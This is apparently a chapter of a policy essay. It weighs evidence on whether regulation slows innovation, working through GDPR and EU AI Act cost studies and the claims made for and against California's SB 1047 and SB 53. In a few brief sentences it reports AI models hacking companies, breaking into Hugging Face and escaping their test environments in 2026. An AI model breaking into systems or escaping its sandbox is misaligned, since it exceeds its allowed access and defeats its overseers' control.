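On 15 October, Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its licence has limited commercial terms that let many but not all developers use it free of charge. Meta had therefore returned to open releases by the autumn, after departing from them earlier in 2026.

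Meta closed its model in April, though no American licensing law forced it to. In August Fortune described the American market as increasingly dominated by companies that keep their best models closed. So some of the concentration that Andreessen and LeCun feared had arrived without the regulation they expected to cause it. The cost of training and the companies' own business plans are more likely explanations. A licensing requirement might still have increased concentration, but nobody can test this because the United States never adopted one.

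The August essay drew criticism from both sides of the debate. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that open-source AI was important, but said only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's systems. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and reported that it met the company's own thresholds for release. If those safeguards fail, Meta can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Those people can keep using the model whatever Meta decides next, but very few of them could afford to train its successor.

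## The evidence on whether regulation slows innovation

Most of the arguments so far depend on how much a rule slows companies down, but few of the speakers estimated this. Many relied on a general belief that regulation kills innovation. Economists have tested that belief on labour, privacy and environmental law, and a few researchers have recently tried to test it on AI rules.

### What researchers can count

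A rule can reduce one kind of innovation and leave another alone, so the slogan has to become several separate claims.

| Claim | What researchers count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Companies do less research | Patents, research spending | Many patents are trivial, and companies keep some discoveries secret |
| Fewer new products appear | Apps or devices on sale | A harmful product counts the same as a useful one |
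| Investors put in less money | Number and size of deals | A few huge deals can dominate the total |
| Fewer companies start | New firms in a sector | Founders may have started a firm in another sector |
| Companies or people leave | Addresses of firms and inventors | A firm can move its headquarters on paper and leave its staff where they are |

To measure a law's effect, economists would ideally compare the companies it covers with identical companies it doesn't. When a law covers the whole EU, no such group exists there, so they often use American companies. But the law can affect American companies too. If an investor moves €1 million from a start-up in Paris to one in Boston, the investment gap between the EU and the US grows by €2 million, although the EU has lost only €1 million and total investment hasn't changed.

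Timing also complicates these studies, because companies adapt before a law takes effect. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before it began to apply, so a study that uses 2017 as its baseline may miss changes companies had already made.

Lawmakers may also have wanted fewer products. If a privacy law drives out an app that secretly copied its users' contact lists, that counts under ΔT, the fall in the target risk, while the loss of a useful and harmless app counts under B.

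### French companies with 49 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) compares companies within France, where those with 50 or more employees face much heavier labour regulation than smaller ones. A company with 49 employees that invents something useful may need to hire people and take on the costs of the heavier rules, so it gains less from inventing. The data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, with innovation measured by patent applications, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2021), a Washington think tank.

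Aghion and colleagues found that the share of firms that innovate drops just below the regulatory threshold. When demand for their products grew, firms just below the threshold also increased their innovation by less than other firms did. In the working-paper version, the researchers used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduced innovation by 5.4% and welfare by the equivalent of 2.2% of consumption. Four-fifths of the welfare loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest came from lower entry and a shift towards smaller firms.

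The harm fell only on incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. The likely reason, according to a brief of the same name from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is that a firm that decides to innovate despite the cost will aim for something big enough to help it grow well past 50 employees.

This is the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, because firms with 45 employees and firms with 55 operate under the same government and in the same economy. The national figure is less certain because it depends on the model. The study also complicates the case for exempting small companies from AI rules. An exemption spares them the cost of complying, but it gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stay there. Few AI developers are close to the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, but a developer could easily keep a training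 run just under the 10^25 operations above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

### Apps and investment after the GDPR

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how developers decide to launch apps and how users choose among them, they estimated that the law would reduce both total app use and the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

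Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group of apps unaffected by the law and left out a key variable. They thought other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better, and that the study had probably overestimated the law's effect on them. For example, Google removes apps for its own reasons, so we can't tell who removed an app in 2018 or why just from the fact that it disappeared. The drop in new apps is perhaps more worrying, since nobody can know which of the missing apps would have become popular, but that result has no comparison group either.

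NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, notes that European apps also became less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on this change, but wrote that whatever the privacy benefits were, they came at a substantial cost in lost innovation. Their estimate of that loss is an estimate of B. Judging whether the law was worthwhile also requires an estimate of ΔT.

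Venture investment does have a comparison group, though an imperfect one. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in European technology companies with deals in American ones before and after May 2018. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* gives their early results as 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, relative to the United States. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 50% in total investment:

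1 − (0.824 × 0.604) ≈ 0.50

ITIF (2018) said in November that venture capital in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent", and that the study had validated predictions of harm. But the study also estimated the change in total funding directly, and found a drop of about 15% relative to America ($3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million for each week, place and broad type of technology). Because both figures compare Europe with America, European investment need not have fallen by either amount, and part of the gap could have come from faster growth in America.

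The final version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, still reports fewer deals and less money raised after May 2018, and much smaller effects between 2016 and 2018. The declines were largest for new companies, companies that work with data and companies that sell to consumers. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* puts the relative drop at 36%. The GDPR probably caused some of the decline, since the decline appeared when the law took effect and was largest among the companies most exposed to it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and published figures range from 15% to 50%.

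In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that American investors were less likely to lead a European deal or to invest alone after the GDPR. A lead investor has to examine a company closely, and American firms may have felt less able to judge whether a European start-up complied with an unfamiliar law.

Investment in AI will be harder to study. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. Infrastructure appeared to account for 65% of Europe's AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% when the researchers counted EU members alone. Because a few deals can change the totals this much, a single data-centre deal could hide a law's effect or be mistaken for it.

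### The Porter hypothesis and Bradford's explanation

Some economists think rules can increase innovation. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to find cleaner and cheaper methods that they had overlooked, and that the savings can repay part or all of the cost of complying. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) report some support for the weak version of this hypothesis, that rules prompt some innovation, and continuing dispute over the strong version, that companies end up better off.

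The weak version is plausible for AI, because a duty to test models for dangerous abilities would create demand for better tests. But it would not follow that the developers who paid for those tests gained more than they spent, or that they would release their next model sooner.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the attack on deregulation described in the first section, claims more than this. It treats the Porter hypothesis as showing that regulation need not involve sacrifice, and says that "the same logic applies to AI". Its early data on AI rules begin with a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth in digital assets (cryptocurrencies and similar products). The survey is not evidence about AI rules, so it fails the second check as badly as anything in Andreessen's manifesto.

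In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the law professor Anu Bradford accepts that Europe has produced few large technology companies but denies that its digital laws are the reason. She points to a market still divided by language and national law, shallow capital markets, harsh treatment of bankruptcy and less success in attracting foreign talent. The timing supports her. Amazon and Google were dominant long before the GDPR, so the law can't explain why neither was European. It could still have widened the gap, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made roughly that argument about regulation in general in a 2024 report on European competitiveness.

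Tomić and Dragičević used figures for 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much each of several causes contributes to the United States spending a larger share of its income on research than the EU does. Regulation explained 1.7% of the difference, with a 95% range from −4% to 9.7%. Fragmented capital markets explained 51%, the mix of industries 48% and public research spending 34%.

These percentages add up to far more than 100 because the causes overlap, so the 1.7% is not a share of a total. Total research spending includes public research spending, so the second necessarily helps to explain the first. The measure of regulation is an OECD index of rules that restrict competition in product markets, which is a poor proxy for privacy or AI law. The result supports Bradford's view that Europe has larger problems than regulation in general, but it provides little evidence about the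 effect of any digital law.

Their patent figures address the question more directly. Applications to the European Patent Office for privacy and security technology grew by 23% from the EU and 47% from the United States between 2015–17 and 2019–22. When the researchers counted only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three countries, the EU's grew faster, by 71% compared with 44% for America's. They call these high-quality patents and conclude that the law displaced trivial filings. That may be right, but the filter selects for international teams and would exclude a good invention by four engineers in Munich.

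The researchers also tested whether European inventors leave. In 2022, US organizations applied for about 77 AI patents on work done in the EU, while EU organizations applied for 98 on work done in the United States. The researchers treat this as evidence against a brain drain. However, patent records give the inventor's current address. A French engineer who moves to California and invents something there counts as an American inventor, so the figures miss inventors who have left Europe.

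### The price of the EU AI Act

The best-known estimate of what AI rules would cost comes from a study for the European Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took a hypothetical typical AI system worth €170,000 and listed the work needed to meet five requirements: on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They estimated that this work would take 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, or €10,977. Extra data, security tests and a fifth of one employee's time brought the yearly cost to €29,277, or 17.22% of the system's value.

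That July Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Benjamin Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF. In the Commission's study, the higher forecast of AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and

€182 billion × 17.22% ≈ €31.3 billion

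Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, inferred that Mueller had done roughly this calculation. His figure for 2025 alone, €10.9 billion, is a little below the study's €11.4 billion, so his inputs may have differed slightly. The researchers called the result a gross exaggeration in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that grade students or screen job applicants, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. Companies also do some of the required work already.

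The table applies these corrections one at a time, using the study's yearly figures and its higher forecast throughout. The last row replaces the 10% with a third.

| Assumptions | Cost to the EU, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All systems covered, no credit for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| All systems covered, with credit for existing practice | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of systems covered, with credit | €2.4 billion |
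| The same, plus the cost of outside certification | €4.4 billion |
| A third of systems covered, with credit and certification | €14.7 billion |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Mueller made this point in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He could not reasonably apply the full cost to every system, because the draft law did not. But the 10% was also an assumption, the midpoint of the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms, which suggested that a third or more of systems might count as high-risk. That share could be too high, because start-ups worried about the law may have been more likely to respond. Even at a third, the cost would be less than half of Mueller's figure.

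The credit for existing practice is also questionable. Renda and colleagues assumed that a company could avoid at most half the cost and ranked industries by how intensively they use data, without observing what companies were doing. When the Commission argued that companies had to make their systems accurate and robust anyway in order to sell them, Mueller told Tech Monitor that this would undermine the need for the law. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies. Mueller had a point. Work that companies would do without the law adds nothing to the law's cost or to its reduction of the target risk, so an analyst who subtracts that work from the cost must also subtract it from ΔT. The law's benefit then comes from the companies that would have skipped the work.

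CEPS was less fair to Mueller on small companies. Mueller had written that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that the study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (audited procedures for checking products), plus €71,400 a year, and that Mueller had probably just added the two. But the study also adds them, giving a first-year total of up to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. Mueller's mistake was to apply that total to a smaller business, with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a company with 50 employees, the study estimates €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the company already has such a system.

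Mueller's other headline claim, that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%, depends on an assumption about how companies react to higher costs. If they keep their budgets fixed and every system costs 17% more, they can afford about 15% fewer systems. If only a tenth of the systems cost that much more, they can afford about 2% fewer. Companies could cut back further, but the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gives no reason to think they would.

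The figure in the Commission's study is too low. Most of the experts at a workshop on the estimates said that the study's wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it raises the yearly cost to about €53,000, or 31% of the system's value. The researchers also say that they did not estimate the cost of delay, although companies would have to wait for certification before they could sell anything.

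In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticized the Commission's analysis as well as the Center's, and described the Center as a high-profile American lobbyist. Readers may want to know that, but they can see the faults in the €31 billion figure from the arithmetic alone.

Inflated figures for the Act continued to appear after 2021. An industry article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cites an estimate by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. The same number appears in the Commission's study as the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. The study's upper estimate for the EU is €726 million, or about €1.5 billion with certification. The match could be a coincidence, but it is worth checking where the figure came from before quoting it.

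Neither side's total can be checked against actual spending. The study assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but according to *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies were not legally required to spend any of this money by 2025.

### Early studies of the AI Act

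The postponement also limits what anyone can learn from the Act so far. Its duties on makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but most research concerns the law's announcement.

Tomić and Dragičević report that European applications for patents on core AI methods grew by 98%, against 79% for American ones, and count the Act among three packages that did not suppress innovation. But their "after" period is only 2021, the year the Commission proposed the law, which the EU adopted in 2024. Teams that applied for patents in 2021 had generally begun their research before the draft was published. Tomić and Dragičević also compared Europe with an artificial benchmark built from American, British, South Korean and Swiss data. Europe did slightly better than the benchmark, but chance could easily explain the difference.

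Medical AI gives a somewhat better test. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared device approvals, patents and venture funding over six years, before and after the Act's announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change except in one OECD dataset, which showed a difference between EU and non-EU countries. Makers of medical devices already needed approval under older laws, so the Act may have changed less for them than for a company that sells software to employers.

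In a survey described in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly on data handling and safety checks. Sixty percent said they had not. The survey is direct evidence that rules change products, but it doesn't show whether the lost features were valuable or whether they were the ones the rules were meant to stop.

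Any study that compares Europe with America after 2021 also has to account for the effect of ChatGPT, which an American company released in November 2022. Investors then put large sums into AI companies in the United States, and they would presumably have done so whatever the EU had proposed.

### Whether the findings apply to frontier developers

The GDPR restricted the use of personal data to sell advertising, which many apps relied on for income, whereas a duty to test a model or publish a safety plan takes away no source of income. The investment studies also found the most harm among new companies, but a safety law for frontier developers covers a few companies that raise billions of dollars at a time.

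The cost estimates for the AI Act apply just as poorly to frontier developers. A yearly cost of €29,277 is a serious burden on a system worth €170,000, but it is only 0.03% of the cost of training a €100 million model. A frontier developer's duties would be heavier, but even a hundred times that yearly cost would be only about 3% of the training cost.

An opponent of such laws could use the French result as a rough upper range. If a safety law slowed frontier developers by 5.4%, as much as a large body of labour rules is supposed to have slowed innovation in France, they would lose just under three weeks a year. That is about as much as in the earlier example of a 5% slowdown, which left most of the American lead over China intact after a year. However, there is no particular reason to expect a 5.4% slowdown, and frontier developers hope to produce the kind of radical innovation that the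 French rules did not reduce.

Some of the evidence does apply to AI regulation. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to thousands of ordinary companies, as the GDPR did, and could discourage small ones in the same way. Large developers also sometimes keep products out of Europe. Tomić and Dragičević mention two cases from 2024, when Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models in the EU and Apple held back its new AI features. Meta objected mainly to privacy law and Apple to competition law, so neither case shows what a safety duty would do. Apple released its features there the following spring, a delay of several months for Europeans that did not set back the technology itself.

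California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026 without any obvious break in their releases, though nobody knows how quickly they would have released models without it. Statistics will not settle the question, because there are only half a dozen AI companies to compare, while a study of French firms could compare 150,000. The companies could supply much of the missing evidence, because they know when each model was ready, when they released it, and how many of the days in between went to work they did only because a law required it.

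## California's SB 1047 and what its opponents said it would do

State Senator Scott Wiener (not the law professor Jonathan Wiener) introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Legislators amended it at least eight times before passing it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because of the amendments, some of the opponents' claims fairly described one version of the bill but were false of the next.

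### What the final bill required

The final version of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained using more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, they would have needed a way to shut it down and a written safety plan, which they would have had to publish with any secrets removed. The bill also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's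 attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a first violation involving a model that took $100 million of computing to train could bring a penalty of up to $10 million. The final text also allowed an injunction against any violation, even if no one had been harmed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an analysis from two days before the veto, is therefore not quite right that the attorney general could sue only after harm or an imminent threat.

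### How the text changed

In April, the Legislature's definition of a covered model included no minimum cost. The Legislature added the $100 million minimum on 5 June. A report by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), sets out the next round of amendments, which followed on 20 June. In August Senator Wiener proposed further changes in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. (The center's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors.)

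| Version | Models covered | Standard of safety | Statements under penalty of perjury | What the developer must be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Over 10^26 operations, or as capable as such a model was in 2024 | "Reasonable assurance"; exemption for models whose developer can "reasonably exclude" dangerous abilities | Yes | Copies that "a person" holds or controls |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | "Reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty" | Yes | Copies that the developer or a data-centre operator holds or controls |
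| 20 June | The same, plus models fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations at any cost | "Reasonable assurance" | Yes | "A covered model", and copies that the developer controls |
| August (final) | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | "Reasonable care" | No | Only models and copies that the developer controls |

Start-ups had good reason to object to the April version. It covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model did in 2024, so it would soon have reached small companies. Suppose such a model cost $100 million to train in 2024. If chips improve 1.32-fold a year and algorithms sixfold, the rates used earlier in discussing a pause, an equally good model would cost about $13 million in 2025 and $1.6 million in 2026. Its developer might have qualified for the exemption, but would have had to sign a certificate under penalty of perjury to claim it.

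### Jail, and proof that a model is safe

In June, Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, wrote a letter opposing the bill, and roughly 140 AI start-ups signed the letter. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes its warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The bill did then require a certificate under penalty of perjury. As Chamber of Progress noted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, California can punish perjury with up to four years in prison. But perjury means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so a developer who honestly judged a model safe and turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. Y Combinator's claim was therefore false even when it was made, and after August the bill no longer mentioned perjury.

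Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) made a better argument in a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August. The firm pointed out that a company officer would have to swear to the size of possible catastrophes and the chance that the safety plan would fail. These are matters of judgement, and a16z expected lawyers to advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited a study of financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed too much. This was a good reason to drop the oath, and legislators did so that month. Brookings doubted that dropping it changed much, because prosecutors rarely charge people with perjury and seldom win when they do.

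Anjney Midha, a partner at the same firm, made a related claim on 19 June in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. He said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazards the bill listed, and asked how anybody could prove a negative (Midha, 2024). But two weeks earlier, legislators had written into the bill that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

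Chamber of Progress, a trade association, quoted the bill as making developers affirm that a model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. It left out the words "provide reasonable assurance that", which come just before this passage in the June text. The omission made the standard, which was demanding, look impossible to meet.

Opponents had a fair complaint that the bill was vague. a16z observed that it said what "reasonable assurance" did not mean but never defined the term. In August, legislators replaced that standard with "reasonable care", which courts have applied to other kinds of accident for centuries. Brookings thought the change probably weakened the safety requirements and increased legal certainty.

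Senator Wiener also oversimplified what the bill would do. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (1 July 2024), he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. Even the narrower final bill allowed penalties for an imminent threat and injunctions before any harm occurred.

### Whether the bill covered start-ups

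Midha thought the $100 million minimum would not protect start-ups because nobody knew what to count towards it. He asked whether it included researchers' salaries, data or earlier training runs. The 5 June version of the bill had already resolved most of this by counting only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices.

In August a16z argued that even early-stage AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it said that many had raised more than that from investors. But a company that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff, and may train several models. A few start-ups would have passed the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing for a single model, but a company that can spend that much could also afford legal help.

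The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger. It wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuned models "regardless of training costs", and the version at the time set no minimum cost for them. Brookings treats the claim as a misreading, which is too harsh. The bill did set a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. At the rate of chip improvement used above, that cost would fall to about $7.5 million in five years, so the $10 million minimum that legislators added later in August was a sensible correction.

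But a16z also said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. That was false, because people who fine-tuned a covered model counted as developers only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to do it. a16z also named three existing models above that figure (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1) and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. Those three were trained from scratch, so the higher threshold of 10^26 operations applied to them. According to Senator Wiener, no publicly released model had reached it by July.

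Chamber of Progress claimed that the bill favoured large companies because start-ups rely on frontier models while large companies prefer derivatives of them. This is roughly backwards, because most start-ups build on a model that a larger company has trained, and the bill placed its main duties on the company that trained it. The bill could still have hurt start-ups if it had led large developers to stop publishing their models.

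### Whether the bill would have ended open models

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued against SB 1047 in Fortune on 6 August 2024. Li (2024) objected above all to the shutdown requirement, which opponents called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete, and that students and academics would lose access to the models they study.

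At the time, the bill's definition of a full shutdown listed "a covered model" on one line and, on another, derivatives "controlled by a developer", which included unmodified copies. The first line had no such limit, so it could have applied to a model that its developer had already given away. For this reason, Brookings found it ambiguous whether Li had misrepresented the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had told open-source developers that they could "rest easy", and Senator Wiener had written that the June amendments made the limit "crystal clear", but a16z pointed out four days before Li's article appeared that they had not. Li's objection was reasonable when she made it, and legislators resolved it by the end of the month by adding "controlled by a developer" to the first line too.

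Even after the amendment, open-weight developers had to take reasonable care over copies that other people modified, and their tests had to account for those modifications. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model without its safeguards could help somebody build a weapon, a court might well decide that the developer had been careless to publish it.

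Opponents predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier in a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute. The law professor Mark Lemley, interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments. The effect on open models was the opponents' best argument against the final bill. However, if a model really was that dangerous, the bill was meant to keep its weights private, and that effect counts under ΔT. The loss would have been harmless models that nervous developers kept closed, and nobody estimated how many there would be.

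The added risk to developers also depended on existing law. Senator Wiener said that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. a16z replied that developers' contracts with their users usually block such claims when the loss is purely financial. That is true, but those contracts would hardly protect a developer whose model had helped kill people who never signed one. The bill also excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

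### The letters from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 21 August, six days after the last major amendments passed in committee, two of the companies that the bill would regulate sent letters about it. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in its letter to Senator Wiener, arguing that frontier models raise national security questions, which belong with federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state".

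OpenAI did not say which provision would drive them out, how many would leave or how much the rules would cost. It quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who had written on 7 August, before the bill was amended, of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said on 19 August that the amended bill was better but still had substantial problems.

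In a letter to Newsom signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It thought the required safety plans resembled policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and that the law would stop companies from making misleading statements about their plans. If so, it is hard to see why OpenAI's engineers would leave over the same requirement.

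Anthropic also criticized the bill's unclear rules for auditors, the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought employees could abuse. It expected these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint. It partly agreed with OpenAI on national security but doubted that Congress would act in time.

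Neither company gave figures for costs or benefits. Anthropic did far more analysis, since it weighed the provisions separately and had proposed milder ones. It also predicted in its letter that AI could make serious misuse possible in as little as one to three years. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face suggests that Anthropic was roughly right about AI's hacking ability, though no criminal was directing those models.

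Anthropic had its own interests in the bill. It already had the kind of safety policy the bill required, and it had asked for the change that limited penalties before any harm had occurred. Brookings thought this change significantly reduced the bill's power to protect the public.

### Whether companies could escape by leaving

Y Combinator claimed that companies outside California would avoid the bill's burden, and that this would encourage companies in the state to leave. Senator Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. If true, that was a strong reply, because few AI companies would give up customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

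However, the bill did not contain those words. a16z noted that the bill had no explicit link to California, and expected courts to presume that it applied only within the state. A court might have applied it to an out-of-state company that sold its models to Californians, but the veto meant no court had to decide.

To support its warning, the firm noted that California ranked ninth among American states for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. This evidence concerns the technology industry as a whole. In AI, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading companies, according to Newsom's veto message (2024), so the state's existing regulations had evidently not driven them away.

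### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom did not adopt most of the industry's claims, and he did not mention jail or departing engineers. He rejected the view that California should leave the matter to the federal government, and wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that they applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he worried about curtailing innovation.

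The point about size has some merit. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations a year later using about a sixth of the computing, and the new model falls below the threshold. The April version of the bill had a clause that would have covered the new model, but legislators removed it in June, when they added the $100 million minimum that protected start-ups. The bill could not easily have satisfied both the start-ups and Newsom.

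If small models are also dangerous, that is a reason to add a rule for them, not to drop the one for large models. Newsom's point about high-risk settings applies better to an AI system that screens job applicants than to one that might help make a weapon, since someone at home can ask a general-purpose chatbot about pathogens. In a statement released by the California State Senate, Senator Wiener complained that Newsom had found the bill both too weak and too strong, and had not raised these criticisms while there was time to amend it. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support "patently absurd" because leading AI experts had helped write it, though their involvement is not empirical evidence.

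Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that Li would lead the group, and that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

### SB 53 as a partial test

Newsom signed a milder bill by Senator Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The bill followed a report from the group Li helped lead, which had recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

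SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish safety information when they release a new model, and normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state. The law imposes no general duty of reasonable care, does not require audits or a means of shutting a model down, and does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing to train could have cost $100 million.

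The new law adds a $500 million revenue threshold but still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for relying on size, yet he signed another law that does so. He may have thought a crude threshold was acceptable for a duty to publish but not for stricter duties, which would be consistent with his veto message. Still, his decision to sign suggests that the threshold alone was not a decisive objection.

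SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept releasing models that year. None of them seems to have moved its headquarters out of California or withheld a model from Californians because of the law. So far, the broad prediction that any state law on frontier safety would drive companies away looks wrong.

The narrower prediction that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California remains untested. SB 53 omits the parts that most worried SB 1047's opponents, such as liability for modified copies of open models. Opponents can reasonably say that companies stayed because the stronger bill failed. A year is also too short to show whether founders are gradually choosing other states, and the boom in AI investment could hide a small effect.

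Events that same year provide little evidence that the milder law makes anyone safer. It was in force when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments in the summer and autumn of 2026, and its requirement to publish a safety framework did not prevent the escapes. Nobody can tell whether SB 1047's audits would have found the weakness before the models escaped.

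## The campaign to loosen the EU AI Act

Opponents of SB 1047 won a veto. In Europe, the AI Act became law in August 2024, but companies won changes before it passed and later won a delay to some of its requirements. They mainly argued that the Act would drive AI developers and investors away, leaving Europe poorer and dependent on foreign technology.

### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

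The Act regulates most AI by its use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. General-purpose models don't fit this scheme well because people can use them for almost anything. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, legislators added a chapter on these models to the Commission's 2021 draft.

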